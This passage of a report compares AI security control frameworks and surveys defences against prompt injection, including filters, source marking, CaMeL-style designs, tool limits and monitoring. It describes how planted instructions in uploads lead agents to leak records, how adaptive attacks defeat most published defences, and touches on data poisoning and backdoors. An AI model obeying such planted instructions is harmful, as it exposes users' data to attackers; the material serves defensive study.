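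Level 2 gives more assurance, but how much depends on what the auditor examines. Under the guidelines for LOG-15, the auditor of a model provider interviews the responsible staff and then checks a long list of records and settings, for example to confirm that the logs cover every way of reaching the model and that the company uses them to detect hostile inputs. No step has the auditor send the model an attack to check whether the monitoring detects it, so a company could pass LOG-15 with monitoring that misses most attacks. AIS-09 is stricter because the auditor must confirm that the company regularly has testers attack the model.

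The guidelines also contain mistakes. In the version for auditors of cloud providers, the steps under LOG-16 (output monitoring) are about synchronising clocks. They match the steps for LOG-06 in the model providers' version almost word for word, so someone probably pasted them into the wrong place. An auditor who followed them literally would check the servers' clocks but not the model's output, although the CSA does tell auditors to use professional judgement.

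### How the matrix compares with other frameworks

Bregkou compared all 247 controls in the matrix with five other frameworks and counted those with no gap, a partial gap and a full gap. Organisations that already follow one of these frameworks can use the counts to see how much of the matrix is new to them. BSI AIC4 is a German government catalogue for AI cloud services, ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents. The NIST row combines its AI Risk Management Framework with AI 600-1, a companion document on generative AI.

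| Framework | CSA's rating of alignment | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4 | Highest | 210 (85%) | 34 (14%) | 3 (1%) |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | High | 145 (59%) | 97 (39%) | 5 (2%) |
| AIUC-1 (second quarter of 2026) | High | 70 (28%) | 73 (30%) | 104 (42%) |
| EU AI Act | Moderate | 50 (20%) | 112 (45%) | 85 (34%) |
| NIST AI frameworks | Lower | 18 (7%) | 119 (48%) | 110 (45%) |

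"No gap" means that the other framework fully covers a CSA control, so the 20% for the EU AI Act means that the Act fully covers 50 of the matrix's 247 controls. This figure does not measure how much of the Act an organisation satisfies by adopting the matrix, and a company with all 247 controls in place might still be breaking the law. Measuring compliance with the Act would require looking for each of its obligations in the matrix. Catteddu promised such reverse mappings in 2025, but Bregkou's figures measure only how much of the matrix other frameworks cover.

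Bregkou attributes the low figures to differences in purpose. The EU AI Act and the NIST documents cover topics such as transparency, human oversight and risk management, and leave the security of data centres, encryption keys and office computers to other texts, mainly SP 800-53 in NIST's case. BSI AIC4 and the CSA's matrix have much in common because both started from cloud security controls and added AI.

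This explanation is convincing for the counts, but the CSA's ratings are less consistent, so the counts are a better guide. AIUC-1 has a larger share of full gaps than the EU AI Act but gets a better rating. Bregkou attributes this to AIUC-1 deliberately leaving 97 of its 104 full gaps to general security standards such as ISO 27001. The other seven are AI-specific and include AIS-15 on prompt injection and DSP-24 on training data. But Bregkou also calls the NIST gaps deliberate, and NIST gets the lowest rating.

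An organisation with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could set aside the 145 controls with no gap for now and start with the other 102. It should still check some of the 145, because the comparison is between documents and does not measure how well the organisation puts either into practice.

### Relevance without strength

A mark in the threat column shows that a control is relevant to a threat, but not how much it helps. For example, the insurer might defend against manipulation by logging every prompt and by limiting the assistant to the logged-in customer's file, and the two measures would look equal if both were marked. Logging may reveal a theft the next morning, while the restriction prevents most of the theft even when the attacker has complete control of the model.

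Counting marks makes this worse. A threat with 60 controls looks well covered beside one with ten, but the 60 may include many policies and training courses that help slightly with every threat. The guidelines for individual controls don't solve this problem either. They often call for an organisation to measure its results, and for MDS-01 to set its own limits on vulnerabilities and risk, but the guidelines for MDS-01 and LOG-15 don't define what result would be good enough.

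The Cloud Security Alliance could fairly reply that it designed the matrix to help implement, assess and manage AI systems securely across a supply chain. Its *Introductory Guidance to AICM* (2025) describes the matrix this way and names auditors and consultants among its readers. For that purpose, it is more important to know whether a control is relevant, who is responsible for it and what evidence would show that it exists. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) likewise emphasises the assessment, audit and mapping materials in version 1.1 more than the additional controls.

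Leaving strength out is also practical, because a single score in a public spreadsheet could not be right for every organisation. The restriction on customer files greatly helps an insurer whose assistant can reach the claims database, but does nothing for a company whose chatbot only answers questions about opening hours.

The reply defends the matrix well as a checklist. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*, a practitioner's review of the first version, praises the matrix for much the same reason, as a repeatable way for assessors to measure how securely an organisation uses AI. But the reply does not help the insurer that has filtered 247 controls down to 50 and can pay for only ten. The insurer needs to know how well each control works against real attacks and how much a successful attack would cost, and it has to look for both outside the matrix.

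## How are the US government's existing controls mapped to AI threats?

The Cloud Security Alliance wrote new controls for AI, but US federal agencies already have a catalogue of controls, SP 800-53. They use it under NIST's Risk Management Framework, and their assessors know it well. MITRE and NIST have each tried to work out which SP 800-53 controls matter for AI and how to apply them. MITRE finished its mapping, SAFE-AI, in April 2025. NIST is still writing its own as a series of overlays.

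### How SAFE-AI is built

Kressel and colleagues list 40 threats in a table, from prompt injection to attacks on the power supply. Each row has a description of the concern, the relevant controls from SP 800-53, the residual risk and a related attack technique, usually from ATLAS.

The controls are listed in four columns, one for each part of the system. "Environment" means the network, computers and storage. "Platform" means the application, the AI software and the operating system. "Model" is the program that turns an input into an output, and "data" is the material used to train and tune it. The same control can require different work in each column. For example, least privilege, the rule that people and programs get only the access they need, means limiting plug-ins in the platform column and limiting who can open the training files in the data column.

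The row for data poisoning looks like this, with the control codes put into words:

| Part of the row | Content |
|---|---|
| Concern | Poisoned data can bias the system's output or plant a hidden trigger that is hard to detect |
| Environment | Guard the network boundary (SC-07); protect data in transit (SC-08) |
| Platform | None |
| Model | Protect data in transit (SC-08) |
| Data | Limit what people can do without logging in (AC-14); turn off functions nobody needs (CM-07); protect data in transit (SC-08); monitor the system (SI-04); check inputs (SI-10) |
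| Residual risk | The data used as a standard for checking may itself be incomplete or unrepresentative |
| Related technique | Poison Training Data (AML.T0020) |

Most of these controls stop someone from altering data that the organisation already holds or is moving. They would do little against a dataset poisoned before its publisher posted it. Provenance (SR-04) is more useful there, but it appears in a different row, which covers data supplied from outside.

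The four columns also have no obvious place for a retrieval store like the insurer's. The store holds neither training nor tuning data, so it falls outside the data column as Kressel and colleagues define it. An assessor would have to remember to treat it as part of the environment or the platform.

### Six rows compared

Two of the six rows below cover prompt injection, which is direct when the attacker types the instruction and indirect when the model reads it in a document or website. The second column shows the number of entries for environment, platform, model and data, in that order.

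| Threat | Entries by column | Total | Different controls | What the controls mostly do | Stated residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 1, 4, 0, 0 | 5 | 4 | Control who has access; check inputs; scan for malicious code; monitor | Unknown flaws in the model's logic, open to prompts that look harmless |
| Indirect prompt injection | 0, 6, 0, 0 | 6 | 6 | The same checks and monitoring; least privilege; limits on who can change the system; review of logs | The same |
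| Data poisoning | 2, 0, 1, 5 | 8 | 6 | Protect data in transit; guard the network; check inputs | Checks that rely on poor reference data |
| Model poisoning | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | Manage the supply chain | Insiders; attacks that get past careful testing |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 8, 9, 8, 9 | 34 | 15 | Control where information flows; strip out sensitive data; least privilege; protect stored data | Routes for a leak that nobody has identified |
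| Model exposure | 9, 9, 12, 6 | 36 | 15 | Enforce access rules; least privilege; protect stored data; log events | Details that leak through published papers or routine use |

The number of entries ranges from 36 for model exposure (roughly what this report calls model theft) to one for model poisoning. These totals exaggerate the difference because they include a control once for every column it appears in. Model exposure has 15 different controls and data poisoning has six.

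Some of the remaining difference comes from how Kressel and colleagues divided the threats. "Backdoor and malware insertion" has its own row with 34 entries, though a backdoor is one of the main things a poisoner would want to plant. Two more rows, with 20 and 11 entries, cover models and data from outside suppliers. A company worried about a poisoned model should read these three rows as well as the "model poisoning" row, which is the least useful of the four.

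That row also looks incomplete. In the row's description of the concern, Kressel and colleagues recommend controlling access to models and data, testing continually, and recording normal performance so that changes stand out. But the row lists only SR-03, which covers supply chain processes, and omits the SP 800-53 controls for access and assessment that SAFE-AI uses elsewhere.

Even after these corrections, the table covers access control much better than defences for what a model has learned. Fifteen of the 36 entries for model exposure belong to SP 800-53's access control family, and 13 more are for protecting systems and communications. None of SAFE-AI's 100 controls specifies how to train a model to resist hostile instructions, or how to find and remove a backdoor in its weights. Kressel and colleagues chose controls only from SP 800-53, so the table omits any defence without a control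 in that catalogue, and an empty cell doesn't show that no defence exists.

A cell full of controls can also mislead readers about how well a threat is covered. The row for model exposure cites the ATLAS technique for extracting a model through its query interface, yet most of its controls protect files and systems. A customer with a valid account who copied the model by querying it would break few of those access rules. Limiting the number of queries would hinder that customer, but Kressel and colleagues recommend such limits in the row on denial of service, not in the row on model exposure.

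The entries for prompt injection have a similar weakness. Input validation works well when valid input has a fixed format, such as a date or a postcode, but the fraudster's repair estimate is valid text even though it hides an instruction to email customers' records. Least privilege would help the insurer more, because it limits the damage after the model has followed the instruction. Least privilege also appears in the row for excessive agency, where Kressel and colleagues call for human approval of all actions as well, which is demanding for an assistant that handles thousands of requests a day.

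### A hundred controls, most of them familiar

SAFE-AI marks 100 controls in total as affected by AI, and 78 of them are already in NIST's moderate baseline. An agency that has implemented that baseline would therefore mainly need to extend its existing controls to cover models, training data and plug-ins, rather than add new ones. SAFE-AI notes that agencies may also need to change how they describe a control in a system's security plan to address particular weaknesses.

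Of the other 22, seven are only in the high baseline, including penetration testing, in which hired testers attack the system. The remaining 15 are in none of the three baselines. They include provenance and "tainting", which means planting marked data to reveal theft. SAFE-AI has no entry for output filtering (SI-15), although Kressel and colleagues mention that an AI system can leak secrets through poorly filtered answers.

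SAFE-AI also supplies interview questions for assessors, along with sample answers that have blanks for the details. Some questions usefully extend an existing control to AI. For session termination, which normally means logging out an idle user, the assessor asks how the organisation ensures that AI components stop working when the user's session ends. For least privilege, the assessor asks what permissions each plug-in has and how the organisation grants permissions to new plug-ins.

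Other questions suit language models less well. One is how the organisation approves access to the chat to reduce direct prompt injection. This makes sense for an internal tool with 50 users, but the insurer's assistant is open to every customer. The same question appears with little change under environment, platform and data, so an organisation may give the same information three times. The sample answers mostly describe arrangements, such as a list of roles or a named method, so an organisation could fill in every blank truthfully and still have controls that fail under attack.

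When an outside company provides the AI service, Kressel and colleagues expect most of the controls to be "hybrid", meaning that the provider and the organisation each do part of the work. For least privilege, the insurer's supplier would restrict its own engineers' access, while the insurer would restrict the assistant's. The two have to agree who does what before the assessment, or each may assume the other has done it.

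Parts of SAFE-AI probably began as an assessment of a particular system for processing tax forms, since one row of the table discusses Google's DocumentAI product and another gives an example involving the IRS, the US tax agency. The table also gives disclosure the ATLAS label "External Harms" and uses the closer match, "LLM Data Leakage", for a row about metadata. SAFE-AI is a good source of candidate controls, but an organisation should check each row against its own system before adopting it.

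### NIST's overlays

NIST announced its own project in August 2025 with a concept paper. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* presents the paper as a response to requests at a workshop for implementation guidance. NIST decided against a single overlay for all AI because it saw a greater need for detailed overlays for particular types of system. Organisations do not have to use the overlays.

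There are five use cases, which NIST plans to cover in four volumes after a general introduction, NISTIR 8605.

| Use case | Planned volume | Published by 20 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model | 8605B | No overlay or outline |
| Using and fine-tuning predictive AI, such as software that scores job applicants | 8605A | Annotated outline, January 2026 |
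| Security controls for AI developers | 8605C | No overlay or outline |
| Using a single AI agent | 8605D | No overlay or outline |
| Using several agents together | 8605D | No overlay or outline |

NIST has not published a generative AI overlay, so organisations with the most common kind of language model system still have nothing official to adopt. The timetable has slipped more than once. NIST first hoped to issue a draft of one overlay early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In January 2026 it aimed for the third quarter of that fiscal year, which ended in June. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reports that in May Victoria Pillitteri, who manages NIST's security engineering and risk management group, expected the predictive overlay in the summer and the one for agents by early autumn. By 20 October neither had appeared on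 the NIST project page.

The project's new name comes from an executive order issued on 29 September 2026, which requires federal departments to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". Only the wording changed, and "predictive SI" still includes fairly simple software for scoring CVs. NIST left its earlier documents unchanged, so a search for the overlays needs to include both names.

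### One control and how NIST adapted it

The January outline shows how the finished overlays may look. NIST (2026) describes three steps: matching the attacks in its 2025 catalogue to controls in SP 800-53, identifying which of those controls organisations should already have, and adapting the controls to the use case. For the second step, NIST assumes that the organisation has implemented the moderate baseline. A small company that has not would need to implement it first. NIST has asked for other suggestions and intends to revisit the assumption.

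Least privilege (AC-06) is one of 11 controls that the outline works through. In ordinary use, an agency applies it to staff accounts and to programs that run on their behalf. For predictive AI, NIST adds the following guidance:

- Give models and training pipelines, as well as people and services, only the access they need.
- Consider a separate identity for each training pipeline, each service that runs the model and each monitoring agent, with no sharing.
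- Restrict each service account to particular datasets, model files and computing resources.
- Expect the right level of access to change as the system moves from training to use and maintenance.

The entry also records that the control is already in the moderate baseline and applies throughout the system's life, and it lists the attacks in NIST's catalogue that the control addresses. If components have separate identities, an attacker who takes over the account that runs the model cannot also use it to rewrite the training data, and the logs show which component took each action.

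NIST didn't change the requirements of any of the 11 controls. It adapted only the explanatory discussion, except that for vulnerability scanning it also suggests when to scan, such as after a significant change to the model. This fits NIST's view, in *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), that the controls for AI will largely resemble those for any software. SAFE-AI's use of 78 familiar controls also supports this view.

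Some of the guidance will not carry over to language models. For a control that detects unauthorised commands, NIST suggests checking incoming data for system commands, much as software checks for SQL injection. This may work for readings from a factory sensor, where a command would stand out. But ordinary sentences can act as instructions to a language model, and, as David C explained, nothing in the technology separates instructions from data. NIST will therefore need to recommend a different method for this control in the volume on generative AI.

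The outline names 48 further controls that NIST may include. They include output filtering, which SAFE-AI leaves out, and differential privacy, which adds random noise to calculations so that the results reveal little about any one person. Differential privacy can limit what a model learns about individuals during training, so SP 800-53 has at least one control for learned behaviour. NIST has also asked whether it should write new controls to fill gaps in the catalogue.

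The list of attacks that the overlays rely on is also changing. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new attack taxonomy that focuses on agents, with comments open until 18 December. The January outline cites attacks by their numbers in the 2025 edition, so NIST may have to redo some of the matching of controls to attacks before it finishes the series.

### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST's Cyber AI Profile (NIST IR 8596), released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, is easy to confuse with the overlays but is a separate project. It applies the agency's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework lists outcomes, such as "the organisation manages the identities and credentials of its users, services and hardware", and leaves the choice of controls to the reader.

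The draft covers each outcome from three angles: securing AI systems (Secure), using AI to defend a network (Defend) and resisting attackers who use AI (Thwart). For each angle, it gives a priority from 1 to 3, a short explanation of what AI changes, and references to other documents. In a sample row that NIST showed in May 2026, managing identities and credentials had priority 1 for Secure and Thwart and priority 2 for Defend. The row advised giving AI systems their own traceable identities and listed 14 controls from SP 800-53 among its references.

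A reader can therefore find some controls for a given outcome, but cannot look up a threat such as data poisoning and find the controls that reduce it. The profile would help the insurer's managers check whether their security programme has overlooked AI, but not help an engineer decide what to do about uploaded repair estimates.

The draft drew more than 1,400 comments, many about who should do the work. The AI Controls Matrix handles this with five roles. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a meeting on 12 May, proposed four: developers, deployers, governance and end users. NIST was wary of assigning a role to every outcome because organisations divide these jobs differently.

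### The dispute over priorities

The priority ratings were a main subject of the first working session, on 28 April 2026. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for that session, lists three levels. Priority 1 ("High") is for the most critical outcomes, which organisations should typically address at once if they have the resources. Priority 2 is "Moderate". Priority 3 ("Foundational") is for outcomes that matter but may be less urgent.

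Commenters found the ratings unclear. They asked how NIST had arrived at them, and what it meant when the same outcome had different ratings under Secure, Defend and Thwart. The word "foundational" was also confusing, since most people would expect foundational work to come first. One of NIST's proposals was to add a fourth level for work that should come before everything else.

NIST preferred to drop the priority ratings. It argued that a hospital and a shop have different priorities, that the ratings could conflict with those in other profiles an organisation uses, and that AI changes too quickly for the ratings to last. It also worried that a finance department might cite a rating of 3 as a reason not to fund something a security manager needs.

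These are good reasons not to treat the ratings as final, but weaker reasons to have no ratings at all. The draft already allowed organisations to raise or lower a priority to suit their circumstances. A large bank has staff who can produce their own ranking, but a small company may have only NIST's. NIST itself says that priorities help organisations decide what to address first when resources are limited.

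Another of NIST's options, which might have served both, would replace each outcome's priority with a rating of how much AI changes ordinary security practice (minimal, significant or substantial). A company that already had a sound security programme could start with the outcomes rated "substantial". NIST would not have to judge how important each outcome was to every sector, but it would still have to judge how much AI changes security practice, which people also disagree about.

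NIST's draft repeatedly uses the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" where NIST found nothing specific to AI. NIST's example is that encrypting a model's weights is no different from encrypting other stored data. Some commenters objected that language models bring risks beyond standard controls, including prompt attacks and the extraction of weights. Both positions can be right, because encryption protects a stored file whatever it contains but does not prevent attacks made by querying the model. NIST proposed narrower wording, saying in effect that it had identified no AI-specific considerations for a security programme.

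Pillitteri had expected the next version in the summer of 2026, subject to the agency's approval. The project has since adopted the new terminology and is now called NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*. Its page lists its status as "Reviewing Comments" and links only to the preliminary draft, which still contains the priorities.

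## Which controls reduce prompt injection and other manipulation?

The published mappings list controls against prompt injection without measuring how well they work. Researchers have tested many of these controls, and the easiest to install, such as filters, do badly against an attacker who adapts to them. Restricting what a manipulated model can do protects more dependably but makes the system less useful.

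### How injection works

A language model receives instructions and data as one run of text. It learned to follow instructions during training, and it recognises them largely by their wording and position. If a repair estimate contains a sentence worded like an order, the model's most likely continuation may be to obey it. David C partly blames developers, who combine their own instructions with untrusted content and then treat the answer as if a firm boundary had separated the two.

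Direct injection comes from someone using the system, such as a customer who tells the insurer's assistant to forget its rules and approve a claim. In indirect injection, the subject of *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), the system reads the attacker's instruction in outside material such as an email. The attacker therefore needs no account, and the user has done nothing wrong. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that an instruction can also arrive in a tool's output, or enter an assistant's stored memory and remain there for later sessions.

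Jailbreaking usually means getting a model to break its developer's safety rules, for example by giving dangerous advice it would normally withhold. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang treat it as a possible subclass or goal of prompt injection. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish jailbreaking, where a user works against the model's designer, from prompt injection, where an outsider works against the user. The customer who talks the insurer's assistant into approving a claim doesn't quite fit either, since the victim is the company that runs the assistant.

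The choice of controls depends on what the model can do. A jailbroken chatbot with no tools produces bad text, but the same attack on an assistant that can send email or change files may lead it to do something that can't be undone.

### Five groups of control

| Group | Related controls in the AI Controls Matrix | Main effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on inputs and outputs | AIS-09, AIS-10 | Fewer attacks succeed | False alarms, some delay |
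| Marking text, and training models to rank its sources | AIS-15 | Fewer attacks succeed | Little for marking; only the model's developer can do the training |
| Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions | AIS-11, in general terms | Planted text cannot add an action | Some tasks fail; more model calls; rules to maintain |
| Limits on tools, and human approval | AIS-11, AIS-13 | A successful attack does less harm | Lost functions, staff time |
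| Monitoring | LOG-15, LOG-16 | Staff can stop an attack sooner | Storage, staff time, sensitive logs |

Filters, marking and training lower the chance that a model follows a planted instruction. Tool limits, approval and monitoring have little effect on that chance but reduce the damage if the model does follow one. An organisation needs to know which kind of control it is choosing, because the first kind does not limit the damage a successful attack can do.

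Organisations already use several of these controls together. In a January notice (Federal Register, 2026), NIST named least privilege, ranking of instructions and special designs for agents among the measures organisations had begun to adopt.

### How researchers test defences

Many of the tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark from researchers at ETH Zurich. It gives an AI agent tools to use in four simulated settings (an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack and a bank). The agent receives an ordinary task, but something it reads while doing the task contains an attacker's instruction to do something else. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's task. Researchers also count how many ordinary tasks the agent completes, because an agent could block every attack by refusing to do anything.

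An early US government test showed how much results depend on the choice of attacks. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes January 2025 tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, of agents running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that model, developing them on some of the workspace tasks and measuring them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker might not need to know much about the system.

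CAISI also tried each of five harmful tasks 25 times, because a model's answer varies from one attempt to the next. The average attack success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% over 25 attempts. The fraudster in the insurer example could likewise upload 25 estimates.

The five tasks ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing the user's files and demanding a ransom. An average over such different tasks is a poor measure of risk. Stealing files succeeded less often than the average but would do far more damage than the email. Running a malicious program was both damaging and easy to achieve.

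Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so its scores are only of historical interest. For any figure that a supplier quotes, it is still worth asking whether the testers designed their attacks for that system and how many attempts they made.

### Filters on inputs and outputs

An input filter examines text before it reaches the main model and blocks or cleans anything suspicious. It is often a smaller language model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. An output filter checks the main model's answer in the same way. AIS-09 requires organisations to validate, filter, modify or block inputs, and AIS-10 sets the same requirement for outputs.

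Filters are popular because an organisation can add one without changing the model, but they cause false alarms. A customer may legitimately write "please disregard my last letter and pay the attached invoice", which looks a lot like an attack. A strict filter delays that customer's claim, but loosening the filter lets more attacks through.

Lists of forbidden phrases are the weakest kind of control against prompt injection. David C warns against relying on them because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

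The insurer should filter uploads and retrieved passages as well as what customers type, just as it should log them. The Cloud Security Alliance's advice to application providers on AIS-09 gives SQL injection and other familiar web attacks as examples, but its general steps cover every source of input, including data feeds.

Output filters can catch a different failure, in which the assistant passes a planted instruction on to its user. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that summarises a document and repeats a planted instruction to forward the file to an outside address. The assistant takes no action itself, but an employee who trusts the summary might forward the file. Checking the output is also the natural response to OWASP's "improper output handling".

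### Marking text and training models to rank it

Developers can try to add the missing boundary between instructions and data. One method, spotlighting, puts markers around outside text or encodes it so that the model can identify its source. Another, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text. These methods add almost no overhead, and David C notes that even enclosing outside content in simple tags can help.

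A developer can go further by training the model on many examples to ignore instructions in low-ranking text, such as a web page. The operator's standing instructions usually rank above the user's, which rank above anything in a document. An organisation that rents a model cannot do this training, but it can choose a model whose developer has done it well. Models can differ enough for this choice to matter. NIST found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to hijacking than leading US models.

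The Cloud Security Alliance's prompt differentiation control, AIS-15, requires mechanisms that let the model "clearly distinguish" users' instructions from data and from system instructions. The guidelines recommend standard templates, marker strings and tags, and testing with hostile inputs.

Current models cannot meet the standard that the word "clearly" implies. The guidelines also suggest automatic checks that the markers are in place, but an organisation could pass them all with a model that ignores its markers. The hostile tests provide much better evidence. The advice for application providers is mostly about tagging what users type, whereas the insurer is more worried about what its software retrieves.

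### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences in October 2025. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but had generally tested the defences against fixed lists of old attacks or with automatic methods not adjusted to the defence. The team adapted its attacks to each defence, used plenty of computing power, and held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

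| Type of defence | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marking or repeating text | Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for both |
| Protective instructions found by computer search | RPO, against jailbreaks | 96% to 98% |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Training | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks | 100% |
| Filter | Protect AI; PromptGuard; Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
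| Filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |

A fixed test can make a defense look much stronger than it is. The reported success rate of AgentDojo's standard attacks against Meta SecAlign was 2%, but an adaptive attack raised it to 96%. Against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, the standard attacks had success rates as low as 1%.

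The table can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested them on different benchmarks. PIGuard's 71%, for example, does not establish that it is the best filter to buy. The attackers also had advantages that a fraudster might lack, such as seeing how confident a filter was in each decision. But the human participants often had little information and still found a way through every defence they faced. On a selected set of cases, automated search succeeded in 69%, while at least one participant eventually succeeded in every case, though most individual attempts may have failed.

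Combining several filters did not solve the problem either. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, and the insurer might reasonably buy one for that purpose. But the insurer should not treat the filter as a reason to give its assistant a more dangerous tool.

### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

Unlike the 12 defences, CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, changes what decides the system's actions. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's proposal to divide the work between two language models. Untrusted text goes only to a model that cannot act, and the other model plans the actions.

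Suppose an employee asks the insurer's assistant to summarise a repair estimate and email the summary to a colleague, Anna. Following the account by Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. The planning model receives the employee's request and a description of the available tools. It does not receive the estimate.
2. It writes a short computer program: fetch the estimate, have it summarised, email the summary to Anna.
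3. Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the estimate and stores the text where the planning model cannot see it.
4. The second model, which has no tools, reads the estimate and writes the summary.
5. The software keeps a record of where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Before sending the email, it compares this record with a rule for the email tool.
6. If the rule allows the email, the software sends it. If not, it blocks the call.

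The estimate may contain a hidden instruction to look up recent claims and email them to a stranger. The second model might well follow it, but that model can only produce text. The program has no step for looking up claims or emailing a stranger, and the hidden instruction cannot add one.

The attacker can still influence the content. The hidden line might make the summary give the wrong price, and Anna would have no warning. If the employee had asked the assistant to reply to the address printed on the estimate, the attacker would also have chosen the recipient. The rules in step 5 are meant to catch this second attack, so when private data is involved, CaMeL's protection depends on how good those rules are.

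The design makes an agent somewhat less useful. Tallam and Miller, of the company SentinelAI, report that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo under its strict default rules. An undefended agent also fails some tasks, so CaMeL accounts for only part of the 33% that failed. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest and the security as substantially better than that of spotlighting or sandwiching.

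Tallam and Miller list further drawbacks of CaMeL. It roughly doubles the number of model calls. Every tool needs its own rule, and at a large company with hundreds of tools, those rules may contradict each other. CaMeL trusts the user's request, so it offers no protection against direct injection by the insurer's own customers. Information can also leak indirectly. For example, if a program repeats a harmless step once for each unit of a secret number, anyone who can count the repetitions learns the number.

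The design doesn't work for some jobs. If the employee asks the assistant to read a customer's letter and do whatever the customer requests, nobody can write the program before reading the letter.

Systems with several agents need extra care because one agent can pass a planted instruction to another as part of a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with three agents, each protected by CaMeL and running GPT-5.2. One agent read a database of job applicants, another coordinated the work and a third sent messages. The user asked the system to send a summary to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents kept to their plans. However, the coordinator included the summary in its instructions to the messaging agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and sent the applicants'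 data to the outsider.

Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 12.9% is low compared with the rates in the adaptive study, so either the models were already fairly resistant or the attacks were fairly weak. The planner never sees the attacker's text, however clever it is, and that is a better reason to trust the design than these results. Agents completed fewer ordinary tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the drop was modest with the strongest models.

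An organisation that cannot rebuild its system can follow a simpler rule, that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's level. David C takes this rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While the insurer's assistant is reading a customer's upload, it should be able to do only what that customer could do. The fraudster has no right to read other people's claims, so the assistant could not read them either while the estimate was in its prompt.

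### Limits on tools and human approval

David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who controls the prompt also controls every tool that the model can call. If the insurer's assistant can read all claims and email any address, the worst case is that a stranger receives all the claims. Ordinary software can limit what the assistant can do without relying on the model. The insurer could allow emails only to its own staff, or remove the email tool from an assistant that only needs to answer questions.

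OWASP calls the underlying weakness excessive agency. The matrix covers it under AIS-11, whose entire requirement is to "establish security boundaries for agents", and AIS-13, which requires organisations to run tools and plug-ins in isolated environments. Isolation, or sandboxing, keeps a compromised plug-in away from other systems, but Tallam and Miller point out that it does not prevent misuse of a permitted function. If the assistant may send email, a planted instruction can still make it email data out.

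The organisation can require a person's approval for consequential actions that the assistant must still be able to take. The staff time needed depends on how many actions require approval. If the assistant takes 4,000 actions a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, approving everything would take about 33 hours a day. Approving only the 2% that pay money or send data outside the company would take 40 minutes.

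A shorter list also makes people more likely to read each request before approving it. People who face constant requests start approving them without reading, which Tallam and Miller call prompt fatigue. They suggest three tiers, in which the system would carry out low-risk reading after a basic check, ask for quick confirmation before changing the user's own files if untrusted data is involved, and require stronger approval for payments and outside email. The scheme is sensible, but they do not test it.

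Approval also fails if the approver sees a misleading description of the request. A manipulated model may, for example, output "send the customer their documents" as the description of a harmful request. The approval screen should therefore show the actual recipient and files, taken directly from the tool call, and leave out the model's explanation.

### Monitoring

Monitoring helps against prompt injection because attackers usually need several attempts. David C recommends checking the logs for failed tool calls. A planted instruction may ask for a tool that the assistant doesn't have or a file that it isn't allowed to open, and the failed call is an early warning that somebody is experimenting.

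The organisation can also use decoys where appropriate, as the Cloud Security Alliance's guidance on AIS-11 suggests. For example, the insurer could create a fake customer record that no employee has reason to open, and suspend the session whenever the assistant tries to read it.

Alerts help only if they trigger a response before the harm is done. An email takes a second to send, so the most dangerous actions need an automatic stop or an approval step. Monitoring also works poorly against an attacker who practises elsewhere. A fraudster can rent the same model, refine the attack there and upload one estimate that works.

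### Injection results for recent models

Developers now publish prompt injection test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports results that OpenAI added to the GPT-5.6 card in August 2026. Direct attacks on the largest version, Sol, succeeded about 0.05% of the time. Attacks through tools and outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

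Sol's indirect rate is about 75 times its direct rate. A buyer who wants an assistant to read documents should look for the indirect rate, even if the direct one is more prominent.

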